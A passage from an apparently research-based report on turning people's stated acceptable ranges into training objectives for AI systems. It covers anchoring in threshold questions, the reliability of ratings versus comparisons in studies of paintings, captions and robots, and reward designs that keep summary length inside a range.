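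An error in d then directly changes what the system does. If a reader meant 150 words but said 170, and longer summaries earn more reward, the system will write 170 words. If the reward peaks at 120 words, the system will write 120 with either limit. Developers can't count on such a peak, because reward models often favour length, as the early summarisation experiments found.

Li and colleagues' robots show this happening. In three tasks, a robot earned reward for moving forward quickly, and each time step above a speed limit had a cost of 1. The researchers trained robots on the true costs, with a limit of 5 in the main experiment and 20 in another:

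| Robot | Cost with a limit of 5 | Cost with a limit of 20 | Increase in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4.82 | 20.78 | 7.0% |
| Walker2d | 4.88 | 19.54 | 0.6% |
| Humanoid | 5.03 | 19.68 | 6.3% |

The robots used almost their whole allowance of violations each time, though four times as many violations brought little extra reward. A person who said 20 but meant 5 would have got about 15 more violations per run, in one case for less than 1% more reward.

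Labels have the same problem even though nobody states a number. In Dai and colleagues' formula, a cost of zero means an even chance that a labeller would call the answer unsafe. If training brought every answer to a cost of exactly zero, labellers would reject half of them. Dai and colleagues therefore require the average cost to be below zero by some margin. If every answer had a cost of −3, labellers would reject about 5%.

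Random mistakes in the labels are less serious. When Gong and colleagues flipped 10% of the safety labels in four simulated tasks, PreSa stayed within the limit in all four. It did so in two when they flipped 30%. More labels can also help average out random mistakes. But if a number in the question leads most people to say 170 words, more answers will only make the developer more confident in the wrong limit.

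A margin protects against both kinds of error, but how much it reduces performance depends on the task. If a developer thinks readers may overstate their limit by 20 words, they can train the system with a limit 20 words lower, but readers who stated their limit correctly will then get shorter summaries than they would have accepted. For the three robots above, a much stricter limit reduced the reward by at most about 7%. In the box-pushing task, lowering the limit from 35 to 20 reduced the reward by 62%, even though the robot was trained on the true costs.

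## How reliable each kind of answer is

To find out how far to trust people's answers, researchers can check three things:

- *Agreement with oneself*: if a reader says today that 80 words is the shortest acceptable summary, does the same reader say so next week?
- *Agreement with others*: do other readers of the same reports give the same limit?
- *Agreement with an outside truth*: does the answer match something that researchers can establish separately? The editor can confirm a guess about the newsletter's fixed length. For a reader's own taste, the nearest equivalent is later behaviour, such as whether the reader accepts an 80-word summary when it arrives.

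Reliability measures only whether people agree with themselves and each other, so reliable answers can still be wrong. Suppose ten readers compare a fluent summary containing a false figure with a plainer, correct one. If nobody notices the error, all ten may choose the fluent summary, and choose it again a week later. Their answers would be perfectly consistent, but a reward model trained on them would learn to score the summary with the error higher.

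Some agreement also happens by chance. Two people who guess between two options will agree half the time, but two people who guess on a seven-point scale will agree only about 14% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. To compare formats fairly, researchers also turn ratings into comparisons. If a person rates one summary 5 and another 3, the first wins. Equal ratings count as a tie.

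### Where comparisons agree more

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts rate paintings and compare them in pairs. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. Each expert first scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, each expert compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

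| Agreement on the same 612 pairs | Comparisons | Ratings turned into comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four agreed | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Kappa (a version for several people) | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Comparisons did better than ratings on every measure, though by less after correcting for chance. The gap would have looked much larger if the ratings had not been converted into comparisons, because all five experts gave the same score to only 5.7% of paintings.

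The experts used the score scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may come from the paintings, since each group of experts judged a different type. But they had all studied reference paintings for the five score levels and could look at them again while rating, so examples alone did not get the experts to use the scale in the same way.

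In the pairwise comparisons, some experts never called a tie, while others called one for up to a quarter of pairs. Every expert chose the painting shown as A more than half the time (52.8% to 70.0%). If the order of the paintings was random, the experts shared a habit of choosing A, which could have raised agreement without improving anyone's judgement.

When the experts saw 30 of their pairs again, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. The best available check on accuracy was a sorting of the paintings into high, medium and low quality, based on a discussion among experts. Rankings built from comparisons put three paintings, one from each group, in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings built from ratings. Because the sorting is itself expert opinion, a prejudice common among experts would count as correct.

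Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in a much smaller study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*. Eight people judged how well captions described images, answering ten questions in each of three formats. The quality gaps in the table are based on the average scores earlier raters gave the same captions on a five-point scale.

| Task | Agreement between people | Kappa | Average quality gap | Seconds per answer |
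|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one caption | 85% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 10.2 |
| Compare captions of two different images | 95% | 0.85 | 2.57 | 9.5 |
| Compare two captions of one image | 90% | 0.78 | 1.16 | 9.5 |

The 95% is partly due to easy questions, since the captions in those pairs usually differed a lot in quality. Comparing two captions of the same image is a better test. Those captions were slightly closer in quality than the rated ones, yet people still agreed more often. The conversion also left out any two captions that a person scored equally, which should have made the ratings look better.

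Minni and colleagues conclude that comparisons are faster than ratings, but the difference was less than a second. Half of the participants took longer to compare two captions of one image than to rate a caption. The difference may be larger for harder judgements. Minni and colleagues cite a study of art in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10.

Averaging removed much of the disagreement between raters. The scores of any two participants had an average correlation of only 0.65, but the group's average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the earlier raters. A developer who can afford several ratings per item may therefore lose little by using them. (The high correlation shows that two groups of people agreed, and both could have overlooked the same errors in the captions.)

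### Where ratings are faster and train as well

The evidence from simulated robots is more favourable to ratings. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to train a robot in two 30-minute sessions. Participants labelled single video clips, each one or two seconds long, as good or bad in one session and picked the better of two clips in the other. The order of the sessions varied between participants.

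People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. A comparison took 62% longer than a rating on average, and more than twice as long for a running robot called Cheetah, whose clips often looked alike. But each comparison involved two clips, so people judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

In two of the three tasks, the robots could be scored with the simulator's own reward, which neither the participants nor the learning robot used. With seven people per task, robots trained on ratings scored as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The simulator had no reward for the third task, a backflip. Robots learned it from both kinds of answer, and the researchers thought the version learned from ratings looked more like the backflip they wanted. Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, although they liked the two formats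 equally.

White and colleagues did not measure how consistently people rated, and they list this as an open problem. Their results show that ratings can train a robot well, but that is possible even with unreliable answers if there are enough of them. The study with 20 people used only two labels, which made the question close to a threshold question because each person had to decide where "good" began. It may also have understated what ratings can do. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips using between two and eight labels, and three to seven worked better than two or eight.

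A follow-up, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), uses only the order of the ratings. The method takes one clip from each rating class, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and trains the reward model to rank the clips in that order. It doesn't require specified boundaries between the classes.

On four of six simulated tasks, robots trained this way achieved higher final rewards than those trained with the four rival methods, three of which learned from comparisons. Every method received the same number of answers, so the comparison methods used twice as many clips. But a program supplied all the answers, so this test, like the 2017 test of comparisons against scores, doesn't show how well people answer.

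Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate 100 clips in one or both of two tasks, using as many rating classes as they liked. The raters used between 4 and 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to clips that the simulator scored about equally. The new method still trained better robots from these ratings than White and colleagues' method did. Nobody compared clips in this study, so it doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable. The researchers also trained a separate reward model for each person, so they didn't have to combine ratings from people who use the scale differently.

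### When ratings and comparisons conflict

A format can produce reliable answers that still conflict with those from another format. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 of a language model's responses and, separately, comparisons of the same responses. When they converted the ratings into comparisons, the two sets of human judgements disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs in the same two ways, its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4%.

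These figures don't mean that most preferences reversed, because a tie in one format and a winner in the other also counts as a disagreement. People gave the top score of 7 to a large share of answers, so they could easily rate two answers equally and still pick one of them in a comparison. The conflicting pairs were also closer in quality than the others. Even within one format, people often disagreed. A fourth person's comparison matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie.

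Ratings and comparisons conflicted partly because people paid attention to different things in each. In cases that Bansal and colleagues examined, people gave higher ratings to denser answers but chose the more accurate answer when they compared two. Perhaps a factual error is easier to notice when another answer contradicts it. If the two formats lead people to apply different criteria, collecting more ratings and comparisons won't make the results converge.

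The choice of format can also affect which system looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each to pick the best of several answers written by the language model Alpaca-7B, and had people judge the chosen answers in both formats. The table shows the gain in win rate over Alpaca-7B without a reward model:

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings |
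|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| By rating | 4 points | 5 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when people evaluated by comparing, but slightly behind when they evaluated by rating. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation could therefore overestimate how much the system has improved.

### Placing a range among examples

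A single score hides how precisely a person can place an item. Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021), in *Goldilocks*, designed a procedure that asks for a range and lets people compare the new item with examples on the scale. Suppose the scale runs from the least to the most filling meal, with photos of an apple, a sandwich, a plate of pasta and a large pizza. A person places a burger on it as follows:

1. They move the lower marker up from the bottom. They pass the apple, which is clearly less filling, and stop at the sandwich because they can't tell whether the burger is more filling.
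2. They move the upper marker down from the top. They pass the pizza, which is clearly more filling, and stop at the pasta.
3. The burger joins the scale with its range, from sandwich to pasta, and serves as an example for the next meal.

The range covers the meals that the person can't confidently place above or below the burger. It is closer to an uncertainty interval than an acceptance range, and doesn't show whether any of these meals would be filling enough.

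Chen and colleagues recruited 655 online workers for three experiments. The tasks were to judge how toxic a comment was, how filling a meal looked, and how old a person in a portrait was.

In the first experiment, workers placed each item at a single point, rather than a range, on a scale marked with either text labels or seven example items. Compared with labels, examples reduced disagreement between workers by about 13% for both comments and meals, but increased it by about 60% for ages. People already share a numeric scale for age, and the examples replaced its numbers with photos of faces. The researchers therefore used both labels and examples in the full procedure.

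The second experiment measured how consistent workers were with themselves. Workers placed the same item three times in a sequence of 20, again at a single point. On average, their second placement was 6% to 14% of the scale's length away from their first. Showing some workers where they had put the other items made no significant difference. It seemed to help those who had moved the item furthest, but there were too few of them to be sure.

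The third experiment tested the ranges, using only the comments and the meals. Separate workers compared every pair of items within groups of ten and could call a pair indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues checked how well ranges and single scores reproduced the mix of answers for each pair. They counted two items as indistinguishable to a worker if that worker's ranges for them overlapped. They used the single scores in two ways. In the first, they compared each worker's scores directly. In the second, they averaged all the workers' scores and added a margin of error based on how much the workers disagreed.

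| Method | Distance from real comparisons: comments | Distance: meals | Distinct pairs wrongly treated as indistinguishable: comments | Wrongly treated: meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0.33 | 0.42 | 22% | 31% |
| Single scores, compared directly | 0.37 | 0.45 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Averaged scores with a margin of error | 0.45 | 0.60 | 44% | 68% |

For comments, ranges came about 9% closer to the real comparisons than directly compared scores did, and for meals they came 6% closer. This modest lead may not be due entirely to the ranges, because the workers who gave ranges saw both labels and examples, while those who gave single scores saw only labels.

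The ranges were more useful for separating people's own uncertainty from their disagreement with each other. The widths of the ranges had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed about an item (R² below 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect fit). For example, people disagreed a lot about the least filling meals, but their ranges were no wider than for other meals. A developer who saw only the disagreement might conclude that the photos were hard to judge, when people were confident but had different opinions.

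### Estimating a crowd's spread of answers

If a range is more informative than a single score, an even more detailed answer might be better still. Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, tested this with 40 photos of ambiguous facial expressions and five emotion labels from negative to positive. They wanted to predict how 50 other people would divide their answers among the labels, using as little of the crowd workers' time as possible.

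The 1,960 workers each gave one of four types of answer:

- the single best label
- every plausible label
- a ranking of the plausible labels
- 100 tokens divided among the labels according to how likely each one was

Half the answers of each type were the workers' own views and half were guesses about what other workers would choose, which made eight methods in all.

The most efficient method was to have workers tick every label they thought other people would choose. Six of these answers gave a better estimate than ten single labels and took 21.4% less time in total. When workers ticked every label they found plausible themselves, it took eight answers to beat ten single labels, which saved only 3.2% of the time.

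More detailed answers took longer and did worse. When total working time was equal, neither rankings nor tokens did better than single labels. Workers who divided tokens among the labels chose suitable labels about as often as those who ticked boxes, but they put most of their tokens on a few labels, however ambiguous the face was. Chung and colleagues suggest that people may favour the first interpretation they notice, though they did not record the order in which workers chose the labels.

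Several neighbouring labels on an ordered scale form a range, so this result supports asking people for the ends of a range without also asking how likely each value inside it is. People in the ellipse study were also good at marking the ends of a range they already knew.

An answer counted as accurate here if it predicted what other people would say, regardless of what the person in the photo felt. Chung and colleagues warn that guessing other people's answers may work poorly when people disagree because of strong personal views. A reader who accepts only short summaries may be a poor judge of what other readers would accept.

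### Time per answer and information per answer

Answers differ in how much they reveal, so the format that is fastest per answer may not take the least time overall. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A good/bad label or a comparison without ties can carry at most one bit, and a seven-point rating at most about 2.8.

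A label gives less information when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of a robot's clips are bad, as they might be early in training, a good/bad label gives only about 0.29 bits on average. A comparison of two bad clips can still give a full bit if each is equally likely to win. White and colleagues noticed that ratings often fell mostly into one class, and they think this may have limited their method's performance.

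Errors also remove more information than one might expect. A yes-or-no question with evenly split answers provides 0.53 bits if people answer correctly 90% of the time, but only 0.28 bits if they do so 80% of the time. Suppose people rated clips with 80% accuracy and compared them with 90% accuracy. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, comparisons would provide about 4.6 bits a minute and ratings about 3.9, even though comparisons are slower. If accuracy were equal, ratings would provide considerably more information per minute. White and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their speeds alone don't show which format is more efficient.

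Comparing every pair takes 45 answers for 10 items and 1,225 for 50, while the number of ratings grows only in proportion to the number of items. In the painting study, each expert spent roughly 28 minutes on ratings and more than 7 hours on comparisons. The comparisons did improve agreement. A single expert's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the whole panel's when both used comparisons, and 0.79 when both used ratings. A test using an AI model's judgements suggested that far fewer comparisons would have produced nearly the same ranking.

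Zhao and colleagues recommend using comparisons for the order and a few ratings for the scale. For each quality and type of painting, they chose up to six paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on, and used them to fix the positions of scores 2, 3 and 4. They calculated the scores of all the paintings with two formulas. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the chosen paintings.

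For ranges, Chen and colleagues measured the median time that a worker spent on a group of ten items, including training:

| Task | Single scores | All 45 comparisons | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 238 seconds | 502 seconds | 593 seconds |
| Filling meals | 308 seconds | 514 seconds | 430 seconds |

Collecting ranges took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as collecting single scores. But it took 20% to 48% less time than collecting both scores and comparisons, which a developer would otherwise need in order to learn where items belong on the scale and which ones people can't tell apart. If a developer needs only a ranking or an average score, ranges are probably not worth the extra time.

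Scores and comparisons alone don't show the limits of what a reader will accept, so an acceptance range can be worth collecting even if it is slow to collect and somewhat unreliable. But neither *Goldilocks* nor Chung and colleagues' study measured whether people give the same acceptance range twice. The ranges in *Goldilocks* describe which items people can tell apart, and the multiple labels in Chung and colleagues' study describe which answers are plausible.

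A developer can test how reliable readers' stated limits are by asking for them again a few weeks later. The developer can also send readers summaries of various lengths, some just inside their limits and some just outside, without mentioning the limits. If readers happily accept 70-word summaries after saying that 80 words was the minimum, the stated limit is wrong, even if they repeat it every time they are asked.

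## How starting points and scales shift the answers

A reader who says that a summary needs at least 80 words might have said 70 or 90 if the questions had begun with a different number. *Anchoring* is the pull of an arbitrary starting value on a person's answer. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) describes a classic experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among people shown 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 among those shown the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that partial result.

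Every threshold search needs a starting value, and that value can anchor people's answers. In the threshold technique, for example, a patient who is unsure of their limit may treat the first level of risk as a hint about where that limit should be.

### Trading years of life for better health

Health economists use a similar search, called the time trade-off, to measure how bad a health condition is. They ask people to choose between a longer life with the condition and a shorter life in full health, and vary the length of the shorter life until the two seem equally good. If 10 years with the condition seem as good as 3 healthy years, the condition has a value of 0.3, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. These values help health services decide how to spend their money.

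Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, tested whether the first offer affects the result. They recruited 1,249 people from a Norwegian web panel, and 484 of them took part in the main experiment. Each person valued eight conditions, from mild to very severe, by choosing between two lives:

- Life A was 10 to 20 years in full health.
- Life B was 10 years in full health followed by 10 years with the condition.

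Because both lives began with ten healthy years, people could rate a condition as worse than death. If someone found the two lives equally good when Life A lasted 13 years, the condition's value was (13 − 10) / 10, or 0.3.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of 11 starting lengths for Life A, from 10 years to 20. They then shortened Life A by a year if the person chose it and lengthened it by a year if the person chose Life B. Once the choice switched, they used half-year steps to narrow down the answer.

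The highest starting point produced values 0.19 higher than the lowest, a difference of nearly two healthy years out of ten. A condition valued at 0.30 with the lowest start would be valued at 0.49 with the highest. Ten years without the condition would seem to gain a patient 7 healthy years with the lowest start, but 5.1 with the highest.

The estimate of 0.19 leaves out 73 people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. With everyone included, the shift was 0.37. The smaller figure may miss part of the effect, because the researchers excluded 28% of people given the two lowest starting points and only 4% of those given the two highest. Some people were excluded for giving every condition a value of zero or less, which a low starting point could encourage.

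Some people may have called the two lives equal at the first offer just to finish quickly. But when Augestad and colleagues removed those answers, the shift fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

The starting point mostly moved the values for all eight conditions up or down together, much like adding a constant to every reward. It had little effect on the order of the conditions or the gaps between them. The shift is a serious problem for thresholds, because their main advantage over comparisons is that they fix the zero point.

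### Finding the middle of a scale

Sun and colleagues studied midvalue splitting, a method decision analysts use to find out how much people value different parts of a scale. If rents for a flat run from €700 to €1,500, the analyst looks for a rent in between, such that a drop from €1,500 to that rent is worth as much to the person as a further drop to €700. The analyst usually suggests a first value.

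The researchers analysed answers from 320 people in six European countries, who judged both rents and commuting distances of 5 to 20 kilometres. They randomly divided people into five groups, four of which considered two suggested values before naming their own midpoint. In the table, 0 is the lowest rent or distance in the range and 1 is the highest.

| Group | Suggested rents | Average midpoint: rent | Average midpoint: commute |
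|---|---|---|---|
| Low start | €860, then €1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| High start | €1,340, then €1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| No start | None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | €860, then €1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | €1,340, then €860 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

On the full rent scale, answers given after a low start and after a high start differ by about €56. The difference is 0.59 standard deviations for rent and 0.42 for commuting distance, which the researchers call medium effects.

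The last three groups tested remedies. For rent, all three had midpoints between those of the low-start and high-start groups. For commuting distance, the two groups that saw both a low and a high value had midpoints at or just below the low-start group's. Showing people both values therefore doesn't always lead to an answer in the middle. An answer in the middle also isn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows a person's true midpoint.

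The experiment included a consistency check. Each person had earlier adjusted a third flat until it was as attractive as two others, which the method had set at a value of 0.5. The value calculated from the person's later answers should therefore have been 0.5 as well. It came closest with a low start, averaging 0.52, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 with the three remedies and 0.59 with a high start. Something other than the suggested values must have made people's answers inconsistent, and removing those values did not correct it.

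### Asking about money in brackets

The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, uses *unfolding brackets* when someone can't or won't say what an asset is worth. For example, the interviewer might ask whether the person's shares are worth $25,000 or more (Hurd 1997, *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*). If the answer is yes, the next question is about $100,000, and the questions continue until the value falls between two known amounts. This recovers useful information from the many people who refuse to give a figure. In a related survey, 46% of people who owned shares did not say what the shares were worth.

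Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998), in *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, tested how much the first amount matters. They begin with a remark by Kahneman that collecting such answers without varying the anchors is "criminally negligent". Their experiment covered 4,855 people in a survey of Americans aged about 70 and over. They varied the first amount at random, so real spending should have been about the same in every group:

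| First amount in the question | Median monthly spending |
|---|---|
| $500 | $886 |
| $1,000 | $1,090 |
| $2,000 | $1,326 |
| $5,000 | $1,455 |

The results for savings accounts were less regular. Starting amounts of $1,000 to $5,000 all led to a median answer of about $12,000. The median rose to $24,670 with a starting amount of $50,000, but was $19,490 with a starting amount of $200,000. People may give less weight to a number that seems implausible.

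In a comment published with the study, the economist James Smith accepted the result but suggested that spending and savings were probably worst cases. The survey asked about all of a household's monthly spending in one question, and people may not have known which accounts counted as savings accounts.

An experiment on house values supports the idea that anchoring depends on uncertainty. Hurd analysed answers from 7,387 people who were first asked about $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. Some had stated their house's value earlier in the interview, and the first amount had no consistent effect on their answers. Among the others, raising the first amount from $100,000 to $150,000 increased the median from about $92,000 to $100,000, or 9%. Raising it from $50,000 to $100,000 made little difference.

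Anchoring may also matter less across a whole survey than in these experiments. *The Effect of Unfolding Brackets* (2024) found only a small and inconsistent link between the first amount respondents were asked about and average wealth in the Health and Retirement Study's 1998 data, and concluded that anchoring was not a major concern. But it may still matter for readers who have never thought about a minimum summary length, since they are probably more like people guessing last month's spending than people repeating a known house price.

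Changing the first amount between surveys can also create a false trend. The Health and Retirement Study raised the first amount for bank accounts from $5,000 to $50,000 between its first two rounds. The median stayed at $5,000 among people who gave an exact figure but doubled to $10,000 among those who answered bracket questions. A developer who changes the first question between two rounds could wrongly conclude that readers' limits have moved.

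### When saying yes looks like anchoring

People also tend to answer yes when they are unsure, a habit known as acquiescence. In *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data*, van Soest and Hurd (2004) reanalyzed the spending data and found that anchoring played only a minor role in the first bracket question once they accounted for acquiescence.

Acquiescence can produce the same pattern as anchoring. In earlier work, the two researchers estimated that about 17% of people say yes whatever the amount. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people spend less than $500 a month and 95 spend less than $5,000. If they are first asked whether they spend $500 or more, about 2 will wrongly say yes. If they are first asked about $5,000, about 16 will. Starting with the higher amount therefore makes spending look higher, even if nobody took the amount as a hint.

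This analysis covers only the first question, and van Soest and Hurd accept that the first amount can still pull people's answers to later ones. Distinguishing acquiescence from this pull still matters because acquiescence has its own remedy. A developer can ask a question that can't be answered with yes, such as "Is your limit less than 80 words or more than 80 words?" In the house-value experiment, the share of people below any given value was about 6 percentage points lower when the question asked whether the value was a given amount "or more" than when it used this balanced wording.

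### The span of values on offer

The range of possible answers can affect which one people give, even when they know what something is worth. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could sell a card worth exactly $3 to them. Each person stated the lowest price they would accept, and an offer was then drawn at random. If the offer was at least that price, they sold the card for the amount offered. Otherwise they kept the card and its $3. This is the seller's version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, and the best price to state is $3 regardless of the range of offers.

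People nevertheless asked for more when the range was wider. The average request was $2.68 when offers went up to $4, $3.41 when offers went up to $6, and $5.45 when the range was wider still. Some people may not have understood why $3 was the best answer. Horlick and colleagues also suspect that people avoid the ends of a scale. They planned a second experiment with a fixed range of $0 to $12 and cards worth $3, $6 and $9. They expected people to ask too much for the first card, about the right amount for the second and too little for the third.

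A slider for summary length could have the same effect. Readers might set a higher minimum on a slider that goes up to 1,000 words than on one that goes up to 200. The sealed envelope in the chocolate study avoids this cue, because buyers don't need to see a range of possible prices.

### Comparisons are not immune

Pairwise comparisons have no starting value, but the order of the two options can matter, as the painting experts' habit of choosing A suggests. This bias is easier to remove than anchoring. Suppose people choose the first of two equally good summaries 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary whose reward is one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, but with this bias it wins 80% when shown first and 64% when shown second. If the developer randomises the order, it wins about 72% on average, close to the unbiased 73%. The ranking stays the same because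 each summary is shown first equally often.

Randomizing the order of the alternatives doesn't stop the choice of alternatives from affecting the answers. As the bulleted summary example showed, adding an option that nobody ranks first can change which of the others gets the highest reward.

The span of levels can matter too, as with questions about a single price. Such a question is a comparison between having something and keeping the money. Dieng, He and Poder (2020), in *Web Comparison of Three Contingent Valuation Techniques in Women of Childbearing Age*, asked women in Quebec what they would pay for a fertility treatment. They analysed 610 answers, with a different group of women for each format:

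| Format | Average willingness to pay (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Yes or no to one price, between $200 and $5,000 | $4,033 |
| The same, but those who did not say yes then named their own maximum | $1,858 |
| A series of prices, starting at $1,500 | $1,631 |

The single question involves no search, yet its average was more than twice the others. It was also the least certain, with a confidence interval from $1,840 to $6,226. Ten of the 39 women asked about $5,000 said yes, so the average depended partly on statistical assumptions about higher prices that nobody was offered. The groups also differed in income and health, despite random assignment.

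In the second format, the first price strongly influenced the later answers. The researchers estimated this influence at 0.74, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the first price determined the answer). They recommend the third format because it had the narrowest confidence interval. But every search in that format started at $1,500, and the average was $1,631. A shared starting price can narrow the interval by pulling everyone's answers towards it, so a narrow interval doesn't rule out anchoring.

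Different women answered each format in Dieng and colleagues' study, so the results can't show which format influences a given person more. Sutphin and colleagues gave the same people a threshold exercise and a choice experiment, and found similar averages. To compare how easily the two formats sway people, researchers would also have to vary the starting points in the threshold exercise and the order and range of the options in the choice experiment.

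### Which remedies remove the bias

A simple model helps to compare the remedies for anchoring:

answer = (1 − g) × true threshold + g × starting value

Here g is the strength of the pull. The time trade-off experiment suggests a value of about 0.2, since moving the start from 0 to 1 moved the answer by 0.19. Suppose a reader really accepts 80 to 150 words, and g is 0.2:

| Where each search starts | Lower limit found | Upper limit found |
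|---|---|---|
| Always at 40 words | 72 | 128 |
| Always at 200 words | 104 | 160 |
| At 40 or 200 at random, then averaged | 88 | 144 |
| At 40 for the lower limit, 200 for the upper | 72 | 160 |

*Random starts* spread the bias without removing it. The third row is better than a single start at 200, but both limits have moved towards 120, the average starting value, and the range has shrunk from 70 words to 56. Asking more readers won't correct this. Augestad and colleagues likewise argue that the biases from random starts can cancel out for health conditions in the middle of the scale, but that mild conditions will still get values that are too low, and severe ones values that are too high.

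Random starts make it possible to correct for anchoring. The lower limits in the first two rows differ by 32 words and the starts by 160, so g must be 32 / 160, or 0.2. Putting this back into the formula gives the true limit of 80. Hurd and colleagues recommend a similar approach with a more detailed statistical model, and expect it to undo most of the anchoring. Augestad and colleagues are more doubtful, because nobody knows what a person would have said without an anchor. The correction also depends on choosing the right model. A constant g doesn't fit the savings data, where an implausibly high start influenced answers less, and a developer could mistake acquiescence for anchoring.

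*Approaching from both ends* removes the bias only if the two starts are equally far from the true threshold. For a limit of 80 words, the biases from starting at 60 and 100 would cancel out, but those from starting at 40 and 200 would not. Starting at the bottom of the scale for the lower limit and at the top for the upper limit, as in the last row, makes the range too wide at both ends. A range that is too wide is more dangerous than one that is too narrow, because training often pushes a system right up to a limit. A cautious developer could start both searches at 115 words and work outwards, which in this model would give a range of 87 to 143.

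When people state their limits unprompted, the developer's starting value can't anchor them, but they may still anchor on a number they remember. Their answers can also be wrong for other reasons. When Hurd and colleagues asked people directly for their monthly spending, only 64% gave a usable figure, and many of those figures were round numbers such as $500 or $1,000. The median was $1,000, compared with $1,224 in a more detailed survey of households in the same age group.

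A developer can combine these methods by first asking readers for their limits without suggesting a number, then testing each limit with slightly shorter and slightly longer summaries. The reader's own answer then becomes the starting point. If that answer is within 10 words of the true limit, a pull of 0.2 will shift the result by no more than 2 words.

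## Training a system to land inside a range instead of maximising

Once a reader has said that 80 to 150 words is acceptable, the developer still has to turn that range into a training objective. If x is the number of words in a summary, there are three simple ways to do it:

- *A reward of 1 or 0*: r(x) = 1 if 80 ≤ x ≤ 150, and r(x) = 0 otherwise.
- *A penalty for distance*: r(x) = −max(80 − x, 0, x − 150). The penalty is zero inside the range and grows by one point for every word outside it.
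- *A target for the expected result*: 80 ≤ E[x] ≤ 150, where E[x] is the system's average length over many summaries.

The table applies all three to five imaginary systems:

| What the system writes | Average 1-or-0 reward | Average distance reward | Average length | Meets the target for the average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 words | 1 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| Always 155 words | 0 | −5 | 155 | No |
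| Always 400 words | 0 | −250 | 400 | No |
| 120 words nine times in ten, otherwise 400 | 0.9 | −25 | 148 | Yes |
| 20 words half the time, otherwise 210 | 0 | −60 | 115 | Yes |

The first two objectives rank the second and fourth systems in opposite orders. The system that occasionally writes 400 words scores better under the 1-or-0 reward, while the one that always goes five words over scores better under the distance penalty. The better choice depends on whether the reader would throw away a 155-word summary or barely notice the extra five words, so a developer should ask about that too.

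The 1-or-0 reward is also harder to learn from. If a system cuts its summaries from 400 words to 200, its reward stays at 0, so the reward doesn't reflect the improvement. Under the distance penalty, its reward rises from −250 to −50.

A sloped reward can also reflect a reader's uncertainty about where the acceptable range begins. If a reader is sure that 60 words is too short for a summary and 90 is enough, but is unsure about lengths in between, the reward can rise steadily from 0 at 60 words to 1 at 90. An 80-word summary would then receive about 0.67.

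Researchers already use rewards like these to control output length. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types* (2024) describes a rule that reads a target, a lower limit or an upper limit from the user's request and scores the output's length against it. The rule takes almost no computing time and generally did better than a trained reward model, but it only works when the request gives exact limits.

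Other rewards peak at a single length. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses exp(−|target − length| / target), after early trials produced summaries up to five times too long. With a target of 115 words, an 80-word summary scores only 0.74, although the reader would accept it. The formula is better suited to someone who needs one particular length than to someone who is flexible.

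### Passing a range down from step to step

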